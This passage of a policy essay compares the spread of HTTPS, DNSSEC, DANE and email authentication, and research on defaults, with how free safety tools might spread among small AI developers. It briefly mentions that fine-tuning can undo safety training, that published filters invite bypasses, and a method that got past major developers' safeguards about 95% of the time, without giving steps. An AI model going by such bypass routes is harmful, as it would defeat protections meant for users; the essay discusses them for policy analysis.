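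The share of web traffic that is encrypted can't settle whether free certificates or browser warnings drove HTTPS adoption, because a few giant companies dominate that traffic. In the records that *You, the Web and Your Device* examined, only around 13% of domains had adopted HTTPS even partly by June 2016. That year, 20 domains accounted for about 85% of encrypted data, and Google and Facebook alone for about 65%. These large companies did not need a free certificate, and several had moved to HTTPS before Chrome began its warnings.

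Josh Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt, has come to put more emphasis on incentives. In early 2017 he told the security news site Threatpost that it was "no coincidence" that adoption had "exploded" in the month the service launched, though he shared the credit with others. The count of popular sites shows no such explosion, and only 330 of them had a Let's Encrypt certificate in January 2016. Three years after the interview, in *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates*, Aas and Gran (2020) still wrote that nothing drives adoption like ease of use, but added that it "really takes off" when ease comes with incentives. They noted that since 2017 browsers had limited more features to HTTPS and strengthened their warnings, and that many sites had adopted it in response. Between June 2017 and February 2020, the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% to 81% worldwide.

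This later view fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. It also recognizes that ease and pressure can strengthen each other. In 2015, between 55% and 70% of page loads were unencrypted, and a browser that warned users about every one would have driven them away. Free certificates helped make unencrypted pages rare enough to warn about. They also made the warnings fairer to small sites, whose owners could now comply without paying.

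### The sites that never switched

Growth in HTTPS use had largely stopped by about 2020. Thompson and colleagues report that the share of page visits over HTTPS in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely changed since. In Firefox, according to ISRG, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then stayed there. In the United States it is close to 95%.

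Neither Google nor ISRG explains why the two browsers differ so much. Private sites, such as a company's internal pages or a home router's settings page, probably contribute. Many devices on different networks share the address 192.168.0.1, so no authority can verify a single owner and issue a trusted certificate. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, Chrome's figure rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux computers and from 95% to 98% on Windows. ISRG also suspects that internal sites explain much of the unencrypted traffic in Firefox. The browsers' users probably differ as well. Firefox's figures vary widely between countries, and Google's figures for Chrome vary by operating system, with the highest on Macs and ChromeOS computers.

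The owners of the remaining public sites have had access to free certificates for a decade, and the software has become easier to use. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and concluded that for many of them, switching "isn't disproportionately hard, but simply has not received attention". Many used an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors immediately to an encrypted one. The label never had time to appear, so visitors could not see the problem and the companies felt no pressure to fix it.

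This is some of the strongest evidence for the pressure view, because the measure did not spread among these organisations even though adopting it apparently took little work. However, the evidence comes from Google, which wants these companies to switch and may underestimate the work involved. It also applies only to the last few per cent of visits, and does little to explain why the first large group of sites adopted encryption.

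### Chrome's new default warning

Google decided that the plateau would continue unless it did more. Since 2022, Chrome users could turn on a setting that asks for permission before opening an unencrypted site. In October 2025, Google announced that it would turn the setting on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and in October 2026 for everybody, with Chrome 154.

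The change went ahead on schedule, and DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* on 21 October that the warning was on by default for all users. They explained that people often overlook the "Not secure" label, that it cannot appear during a quick redirect, and that it appears only after the visitor's data has been exposed. The new warning appears before Chrome connects, and the visitor has to click to continue. Chrome does not show it for private sites, because their owners usually cannot get a certificate.

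*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early figures from Google in which nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Chrome shows the warning once per site and repeats it only if the user hasn't visited for two weeks. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show such a warning by default. The figures show that the warning is tolerable, but not how many sites have switched because of it.

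Herley's work gives some reason to doubt that warnings protect visitors directly. In 2009 he found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and almost every error came from a legitimate site with a faulty certificate. But a warning that visitors ignore can still worry the site's owner. The fastest fall in unencrypted popular sites followed the introduction of a small label that, by Google's account, many people never noticed.

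Google can now demand changes at short notice. On 3 December 2026, the Chrome security team gave sites until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on a certificate authority's ECDSA P-256 key, a common type (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that still use one. A deadline of about 100 days would have been very harsh when owners renewed certificates by hand. Owners with automatic renewal may not have to do anything, provided that the certificate authority changes its keys in time.

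### What a browser can check

Small AI developers face little comparable pressure. The hobbyists Lee and colleagues studied thought that releasing a model added little risk, and Hugging Face lets developers publish a model with a nearly blank model card. If a fine-tuned model helps someone commit fraud, the victim will probably never learn who trained it. By Anderson's reasoning, making the tools free would not give these developers a reason to use them.

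Pressure worked well on websites partly because a browser can check for a valid certificate in a fraction of a second, on every visit, without human judgment. A platform that hosts models could check just as quickly whether a developer had attached a test report. It would be harder to check whether the tests suited the model or whether the developer had acted on the results. Herley found that when websites demand strong passwords, people choose the weakest ones the rules allow. Developers under pressure to publish a test report might similarly run the easiest test the platform accepts.

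## The case that AI safety cannot be supplied ready-made

A platform that demands a test report from every developer has to decide what the report should show. A web certificate only has to show control of a domain, and people who hold the judgement view think there is no comparable requirement for AI. The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, so somebody who knows the product has to choose the tests, set the filter and decide whether to release.

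### Where the comparison with certificates breaks down

Whether an applicant controls a domain is a yes-or-no question. Aas (2015) explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a basic certificate ties a public key to a domain and carries no information about the site's reputation, safety or operator.

A single verdict on whether an AI tool is safe will rarely be right for every use. François and colleagues mention speech-to-text tools that doctors use to write up consultations. Researchers found racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments in the resulting patient records. A tool with that fault might still be good enough to subtitle a podcast.

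Testing gives incomplete evidence even for one use. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare it with testing ordinary software, where the number of routes through a program grows exponentially with its branches. A program with only 30 yes-or-no branches in a row can have more than a billion routes (2^30). A chatbot accepts any text, so a tester can try only a small sample of inputs and has to guess how the model will behave on the rest. Testing therefore can't guarantee the model's behavior, but it is still useful, since engineers find plenty of bugs in ordinary software despite the same problem.

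Let's Encrypt also had the advantage that browsers could already check certificates and warn users about bad ones. No browser checks whether a chatbot has passed a safety test, and customers don't have to care whether it has. There is also little agreement on what a good test involves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many unsolved problems in how auditors should plan, perform and report their work.

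Encryption barely slows a typical website, according to Aas and colleagues, and it doesn't turn visitors away because of what they ask for, but a content filter can. For example, a tenant might ask a letting company's chatbot how landlords illegally force people out. The tenant may want to recognise harassment, but the question looks like a request for help committing it. Somebody has to decide how many such tenants the company will refuse for each harmful answer it prevents, and the right number is different for a children's game.

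Open weights add another problem, because a fine-tuner loses control of a model once someone downloads it. Spelda and Stritecky point out that a little further training can undo a model's safety training. A bundled filter is even easier to remove. The letting company avoids this problem as long as it runs the model on its own server, where tenants can't change the weights or remove the filter.

### Safety as a property of systems

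Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, turn these doubts about context into a general argument. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and that they must click a link, just as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which a model asked to write the email has no access to. To reliably refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

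Disinformation works the same way. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A more capable model would still lack information about the user's purpose, so it would help some criminals and refuse some innocent people.

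This limits what any tool attached to a model can do. A test report that comes with the weights can describe the model's abilities, but it can't show that the letting company's finished chatbot is safe. A filter that reads one message at a time lacks the same context as the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts over time, because hundreds of requests from one person reveal more than one request does. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. By this reasoning, a free safety service should attach to the server that runs the product. It would do little for a fine-tuner who only publishes files.

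Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions. They say models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. The second exception covers the letting company, whose most likely failure is wrong advice about an eviction, so a ready-made test of housing law could help its founders.

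Part of the essay is now out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least for finding vulnerabilities automatically. Epoch AI's Firefox example has since shown that an open model can cheaply turn security fixes into working attacks. Security teams want that ability as much as criminals do, so the harm still depends on the user. But the ability itself is a property of the model, and an automated test can check for it in the same way for every developer. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which takes skill. This partly concedes the judgement view, since small developers are short of that skill.

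### The padlock and false assurance

A safety measure can do harm if people think it shows more than it does. The best-studied case is the padlock that browsers used to display beside the address of an encrypted site. It meant only that outsiders could not read or alter the traffic, and a dishonest site could have one as easily as an honest site.

Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected other protection as well, and the remaining 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. About half of all respondents thought it meant that entering data was safe. In Britain, only 5% of adults understood the symbol, according to Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on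 your web browser means?*

The Google researchers also showed each participant a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with either the padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% for the settings icon and 50% for no icon. The effect is probably smaller in real life, because a survey about a shop's security draws attention to the icon.

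A field experiment gave a less certain result. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, sent 266 IT staff at a university a fake security warning that linked to either an encrypted or an unencrypted phishing page. Of those who opened the email, 72% clicked the link when the page was encrypted and 60% when it was not. Only about 140 people opened it, so the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

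Criminals got certificates for a growing share of their phishing sites. The security company PhishLabs found them on about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016, according to Richard Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*. The share was 25% a year later and 49% in the third quarter of 2018, according to Engadget's *Half of phishing sites trick you into thinking they're 'secure'* (2018). By early 2021 it had levelled off at 83%, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021).

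These figures sound worse than they are, because phishing sites were largely catching up with legitimate ones. About 86% of the popular sites that Aas and colleagues tracked had encryption by January 2019. Few certificates went to criminals. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) reports that around 1% of the Let's Encrypt sites inspected triggered an antivirus alert. A certificate doesn't help a visitor tell a phishing site from a legitimate one. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found that Danish phishing sites often resembled ordinary, little-visited ones, and that no single feature of the certificate or domain reliably indicated phishing.

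Human checks seem to have kept criminals out better. In early 2021, 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were the basic kind that Let's Encrypt issues. PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with the strictest kind, for which staff examine a company's papers, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. This supports the judgement view, although criminals had little reason to seek a stricter certificate when visitors did not notice the difference.

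Google redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that a neutral settings icon would replace it in September 2023, because people kept reading the padlock as a sign of trustworthiness. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. A platform for AI models could similarly flag models that lack a test report and give no badge to those that have one.

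### Free tools that may mislead developers

Unlike the padlock, which misled visitors, an AI safety tool could mislead the developer who decides whether to release a product. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports this worry about two free filters that OpenAI released in October 2025. Some experts warned that companies might feel protected while attackers studied the filters' published weights for ways around them. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, expected publication to make such filters easier to bypass. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's idea of safety would crowd out research into what different sectors need.

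Evaluations carry a similar risk. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for valid results from a narrow test that people interpret as evidence of broader safety. For example, a good refusal rate on single questions may be weak evidence of safety in long conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on a large literature to conclude that benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy.

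These are good reasons to read a score cautiously, but they don't show that developers with free tools become careless. The padlock studies measured what people believed and did, but nobody seems to have run a similar study on small AI developers.

### The cost view's reply

Let's Encrypt never tried to automate trust either. It automated the lowest level of identity checking, and left the checking of company documents to staff at other certificate authorities and fraud detection to browsers. At first it checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but it stopped in January 2019. Aas and colleagues explain that a site's content can change much faster than its certificates, and that an authority can act only against a whole domain. If one advert on a major news site carried malware, revoking the certificate would affect the entire site. Aas had also argued that criminals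 would go to a less strict authority. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), however, conclude in *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* that weaknesses in the authorities' practices may be a main contributor to the surge in encrypted phishing. Encryption was still worth having, although it did nothing to stop phishing.

A similar division of labour for AI would automate the narrow checks and leave the rest to people, but those people are hard to find. Google had vast amounts of data about the web and dozens of staff working to detect dangerous sites. Any work that an AI safety tool can't do falls to the letting company's two founders, unless a platform or the model's supplier takes it on.

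Partial protection may still be better than none. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan of a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards around 95% of the time. Trager concluded that determined attackers will succeed anyway, but that free filters are useful against everyone else. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute thought free filters would probably help small firms that couldn't train their own. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the related argument that, because human operators get tired and miss things, an AI system that checks their work imperfectly can still help, and should be judged by how much safer it makes the whole arrangement.

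That test has to include false assurance. Suppose a filter stops a share e of harmful answers, but the founders trust it and read fewer transcripts. They then fix fewer faults, and the model produces harmful answers more often, by a share b. The filter still does more good than harm if:

(1 − e) × (1 + b) < 1, or equivalently b < e / (1 − e)

A filter that stops 30% of harmful answers is worth having unless it makes founders so careless that their systems produce at least 43% more of them. If it stops 90%, harmful answers would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. False assurance is therefore a much more serious objection to weak measures than to strong ones.

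### What evidence would decide

| Measure | Evidence for the cost view | Evidence for the judgement view |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Developers with free automatic tests fix more faults or hold back more bad releases than similar developers without them | Developers ignore the reports or stop checking after a pass, or the scores fail to predict problems in the product |
| Content filters | Fewer harmful answers reach users, and developers are content with the standard settings | The standard settings refuse too many good requests in some products and miss too much in others |
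| Weight protection | Theft and tampering become rarer when hosts sign and secure weights by default | Most losses come from decisions that software can't make, such as whom to trust with access |

Weight protection looks most like a certificate, since a digital signature either matches a file or doesn't. The view that safety requires judgement is most plausible for evaluations, where a developer must interpret the result and decide what to do about it.

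A platform could collect much of this evidence by switching a measure on for a random half of its new developers, then comparing how many faults the two groups fix and how much harm their products do. The trial would need more participants than Ma and colleagues had, but Hugging Face should be able to find them easily. By the standard formula, each group needs about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Ma and colleagues found, between 60% and 72%.

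## Do people keep the defaults they are given?

Turning a safety measure on by default does little good if small developers turn it off. Most research on defaults concerns savers, patients and shoppers, who often keep the default. Developers may be less likely to, because they know more about their software than a new employee knows about pensions, and they can often undo a default by editing one line of code.

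### Why a default might hold

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it. They may also see it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

The effort of changing a default should deter developers less than it deters pension savers. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), a study of American pension plans, cites an economic model in which changing a pension contribution is as much trouble to a worker as losing $250. Together with job turnover and the plans' rules, that much trouble is enough to explain why workers keep their default contributions. A developer whose time is worth $60 an hour and who can remove a filter in five minutes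 loses $5 worth of time.

But the developer still has to work out whether removing the filter is wise, and being able to edit code does not make that easier. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, the same increase that a 50% matching payment would have produced. Further tests suggested that people kept the default mainly because they put off the decision and because thinking through the alternatives was hard.

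When a default works as implied advice, its effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. A developer might accept a software library's encryption settings as expert advice but reject its maintainers' opinion of what a chatbot may discuss. The hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA who compared restricted models to a dull knife would probably not see a built-in filter as a recommendation.

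Loss aversion depends on what the developer had before. If a filter was running from the first day of a project, removing it may feel like giving up protection. If the filter is added in an update to a product that already worked, the developer is more likely to notice the answers it blocks. Jachimowicz and colleagues also expected people with little experience of a choice to be more attached to the default, which suggests that experts are less attached to it.

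### Automatic pensions over the long run

The best-known evidence comes from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of an American pension plan. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out than when they had to sign up. Many governments have since adopted automatic enrolment.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions raise saving in the long run. They studied nine companies that introduced one or both between 2005 and 2011. The changes applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The methods and assumptions of earlier studies would have given an average gain of 2.6% of income, but the researchers' fullest estimate was 0.6%, or 77% less.

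Part of the gap closed because employees who had to sign up for themselves did so later, or raised their contributions faster. Many people also left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their pension balances. Late sign-ups and job changes have parallels in software, but cashing in a pension has no close equivalent. Some developers would have added a safety measure eventually, so the default only makes them do it sooner. A developer who starts a new project gets whatever defaults the new tools come with.

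Employees were much less likely to accept the yearly contribution increases than to stay enrolled. Across the 21 pension plans that Choi and colleagues studied, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed at 60% or more for three years, perhaps because employees in the 21 plans were more aware of when the increases would happen. In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2% to 8% of income. But British employees who opted out also lost their employer's contribution, which rose from 1% to 3% of income over the same period.

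Once a saver has enrolled, the money accumulates without further effort, but many safety measures only work if someone follows up on them. In a field experiment with 32,508 high school students, a default increased the number who registered for an achievement test but did not significantly change the number who took it (Kalkstein et al., 2022). Similarly, the two founders of the letting company could receive an automatic evaluation report after every update and never open it.

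### How large the average effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 data sets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting in with opting out. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this research. Results varied greatly, and the default had a significant positive effect in 46 data sets, no significant effect in ten and a significant negative effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, possibly because people hold stronger views about the environment.

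The effect was larger where the default looked like advice or like the status quo. The effort of opting out made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the idea that people keep defaults out of laziness. But few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, and two trained coders had to judge from each study's design which explanations applied.

Experiments that do vary the effort show that it matters. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested, among other things, website requests designed to steer people towards refusing tracking. The odds ratio for agreeing was 0.47 when refusing was the default and 0.38 when agreeing was obstructed (1 would mean no effect). Obstruction therefore mattered about as much as the default. Even so, people agreed to tracking in 53% of cases.

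Researchers still dispute how far to trust averages like these. Defaults are a type of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open and barely alters the incentives. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues combined about 450 results from more than 200 publications on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that unsuccessful studies often go unpublished. When they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and they judged that evidence inconclusive.

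Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that a near-zero average can hide many real effects. The correction assumes that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a cluster of small positive results implies a similar number of unpublished negative ones. The same data are also consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work as intended have an average effect of 0.26.

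Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated their average for defaults, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. A platform should not expect every default to add 27 percentage points. The evidence that defaults can work is still strong, because it includes randomized experiments with real money, such as the one in Afghanistan.

### Asking people instead

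A platform could also leave a measure off by default and encourage developers to turn it on. The best evidence on how well encouragement works comes from *RCTs to Scale*, for which DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services. The 126 trials they analysed covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference.

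We can learn little about defaults from these figures, although people sometimes cite them as evidence. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial with a default change from their main analysis, and the government teams could rarely change defaults. Most of the trials tested letters, emails and reminders. If a platform emailed 10,000 small developers about a free evaluation and the email worked as well as the average government nudge, about 140 more of them would use it.

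People respond more when they can't easily ignore a request to choose. In March 2024, the European Union began requiring phones to show a screen where users pick a web browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android phones.

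The difference probably arose because Apple showed the screen to people who already had an iPhone, while on Android it appeared mainly on new devices. Apple also later removed a button that let people postpone the choice. The 113% gain is on a small base, since Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily iPhone users in the EU over the study period. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the authors. The contrast is still useful to a platform for AI models, because a question shown only when developers open an account would miss everyone who already has one.

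### Security defaults and technical users

Google has used a default to spread two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. In February 2022 it announced it had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and had required more than two million YouTube creators to use the feature. Break-ins to these accounts had fallen by half. Google chose people who already had a suitable backup method on their account, so they had little to do. The result also combines people who could opt out with creators who could not, and most of the users in both groups together were not technical.

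People who run web servers are a closer comparison to developers. Caddy, a web server program, obtains and renews the certificates needed for HTTPS without any action by the user. Aas and colleagues found in 2019 that nearly every server running Caddy used HTTPS. Apache, the most common server program in their data, had an optional module, mod_md, that did similar work, but few people used it. Both were free and automatic. The main difference was that an Apache administrator had to learn about the module and turn it on.

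This result may overstate the effect of defaults, since people who choose Caddy may do so because they want HTTPS. Many of them would have encrypted their sites with any server program. Apache administrators who ignored mod_md did not necessarily neglect encryption either. Aas and colleagues found Let's Encrypt certificates on 36.7 million domains that ran on Apache, and most of the owners had obtained them in other ways, such as through Certbot or a hosting company's control panel. A fairer test would follow the users of one program before and after its default changed, as happened when AI software libraries adopted a safer file format.

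A developer who delegates the setup to an AI coding agent may never see the setting. The professional engineers Bappy and colleagues studied left security out of their first prompts, so the assistant had to make those decisions. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes tests of AI agents in a game from earlier research on people. The player chooses a basket of prizes and can spend points to see what the baskets contain. In half of the games, the player is first offered one basket as a default. The agents were hypersensitive to nudges. Choosing baskets is very different from configuring software, and the models tested are now old. But if newer coding agents behave similarly, a secure default could stay in place even when the developer has the skill to change it.

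### Four ways to provide a safety measure

People often mean quite different things when they call a measure "built in". Apache's module was built in, but it did nothing until somebody turned it on. The table ranks four designs from strongest to weakest by their likely effect on take-up.

| Design | What the developer has to do | Evidence on take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be turned off | Nothing; the only way out is to leave the service or get around the measure | Complete by design while the operator controls the system; little direct comparison with the other designs |
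| On by default | Nothing, unless they want to remove it | An average gain of 27 points over opting in, according to Jachimowicz and colleagues, with wide variation; 40 points in the experiment by Blumenstock and colleagues |
| Offered | Answer a question or respond to a message | 1.4 points for the average government nudge, according to DellaVigna and Linos; much more for some choice screens |
| Available | Find the measure and turn it on | Little use of Apache's module in 2019, according to Aas and colleagues |

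These results come from different people making different choices, so the gaps between the rows are only approximate. The order is most certain for defaults, which researchers have repeatedly tested against opting in. The order is less certain for offers, because a screen that nobody can skip may work better than a default that people dislike.

The possible designs depend on who runs the software. A hosting company can encrypt the weights it stores and give customers no way to turn this off. It can also run a filter on every conversation that passes through its servers. Someone who publishes weights for others to download can at most make a filter the default.

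### When people switch defaults off

People are more likely to override a default that causes them noticeable trouble. Research Live's *New frontiers* describes a heating experiment at the offices of the OECD, an international economic organisation. Lowering the thermostats' default by one degree in winter reduced the average setting. Lowering it by two degrees reduced the average by less, because many people felt cold and turned the heating up. Similarly, if a strict content filter kept blocking tenants' ordinary questions about eviction, the letting company's founders might remove it, whereas they might have kept a milder one.

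Strong opinions also weaken defaults. When the Netherlands proposed in 2016 to register citizens as organ donors unless they objected, the number who opted out rose sharply even before the bill became law. Some hobbyists who object to restrictions on AI models would probably reject a filter that looked compulsory. They might accept a default that signs their files, since signing doesn't change what their models will answer.

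Whether people keep a default also depends on how long they have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. A developer rushing to release a prototype will probably accept the default settings, but may examine them much more closely after a customer complains that the chatbot has refused a reasonable request.

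## Free security measures that stalled until they were required

Caddy's users got encryption automatically, but most free security measures on the internet have to be turned on, and many have spread slowly. Some became widely used when a large company required them, and others never did. Their histories help explain why people don't adopt security measures even when they are free.

### Signed address records

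In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false answers in the servers that look up website addresses in the domain name system (DNS). The remedy, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures to the answers. It needs several parties to cooperate:

1. The domain's owner, or the company that runs its DNS, signs the domain's records.
2. The registry that runs the ending, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key and signs that in turn. The chain continues up to the root of the whole system.
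3. The resolver, the server that looks up addresses for users, checks every signature in the chain.

The first DNSSEC standard appeared in 1997, free software followed, and the DNS root has been signed since 2010. But only 7% of domains had a complete chain in 2025, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The paper reports a validation rate, roughly the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, of 36%.

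Full protection is rarer still, because it requires a signed name and a checking resolver in the same lookup. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Geoff Huston noted that about 3.2% of lookups were for signed names and a third of users had a checking resolver, and estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, found that 9.9% of lookups were for signed names but only 0.57% were validated from end to end. The two estimates use different methods, so protection may not have declined, but there is little sign that it has grown.

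Huston blames the economics. DNSSEC makes answers larger and sometimes slower, and the companies that run resolvers and name servers have to deal with this while gaining little. The browser usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signatures, so it has to confirm the site's identity through its certificate anyway, and the DNSSEC check adds little. In 2024 the most heavily used names of Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were all unsigned, even though these companies could afford DNSSEC and had the engineers to run it.

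In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, a reply to Huston, Lewis (2024) agrees about the economics. Some registries paid for adoption, and it still lagged. But Lewis suspects that the design is also at fault.

DNSSEC also takes effort to set up. APNIC describes owners who want it but fail to get it working because the steps involve several companies whose websites use different terms. Owners have to repeat much of the work when a key changes. A mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, and resolvers can keep the faulty record for hours after the owner corrects it. An owner who adopts DNSSEC accepts a small risk of a very visible failure in return for protection against an attack that most owners will never notice.

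Some registries have removed most of this work by copying Let's Encrypt. The company that runs a domain's DNS publishes the new key's fingerprint in a signed record, and the registry checks it and updates its own record. Under guidelines published in 2026, registries are supposed to reject any update that would break the domain. The guidelines also recommend a lifetime of only 5 to 15 minutes for new records, so an owner can quickly undo a mistake.

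Several national registries, including those of Sweden and Switzerland, already run such systems. Based on the counts in StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026), 60% of .se domains and 53% of .ch domains were signed, compared with 4% of .com domains. Automation should not get credit for the whole gap, because the countries that automated tended to have high adoption anyway, and payments from registries may explain part of it. Still, DNSSEC can spread to more than half of a country's domains, which is strong evidence against the idea that its design makes wide adoption impossible.

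### DANE and the browsers that never supported it

DANE, published in 2012, would have made DNSSEC more valuable by letting a website put the fingerprint of its own certificate in a signed DNS record, which browsers would accept as proof of identity. The owner would not need to buy anything from a certificate authority. Aas and colleagues report that by 2019 hardly any web servers used DANE and no major browser supported it.

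They explain the failure as a chicken-and-egg problem. Browsers had no reason to support DANE while few sites used it, and sites gained nothing from using it until browsers supported it. Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III* adds that early adopters would have had extra work, because they would also have needed an ordinary certificate until nearly all their visitors had updated their browsers, which could have taken many years. Existing browsers already accepted Let's Encrypt certificates, so the first site to use one benefited as much as later sites did.

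Browser makers also had a technical reason to refuse. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015) reports that when Chrome tried to look up a DNS record known to exist, the lookup failed for 4–5% of users, probably because equipment on their networks blocked unusual types of record. Treating a failed lookup as a sign of danger would have cut those users off from working sites, but ignoring failures would have let an attacker with a false certificate avoid detection by blocking the lookup.

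DANE did better in email, where mail servers usually have a more reliable connection to the DNS. Educated Guesswork cites a count from around 2021 of 3 million domains with DANE, compared with 17 million with DNSSEC. Most of the DANE domains belonged to customers of large hosting companies. *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, reports that growth levelled off that year, with a slight decline among .nl domains. The earlier surge probably came mainly from big mail providers turning DANE on for all their customers at once.

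### Email authentication before and after 2024

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from someone else's domain. Three free measures work together to address this, as *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC checks that the address the reader sees matches the domain that passed one of those tests, and lets the owner choose what receiving servers should do if it doesn't: deliver the message as usual ("none"), treat it as spam ("quarantine") or reject it ("reject").

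A DMARC record is one line of text in the DNS, and publishing it usually costs nothing. The hard part is finding every service that legitimately sends mail for the domain. A company may forget that an accounting service sends its invoices. If the company chooses "reject" before adding that service to its settings, its customers may never get the invoices. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend starting with "none" and asking receivers for reports, then moving to "reject" once the reports show that genuine mail passes.

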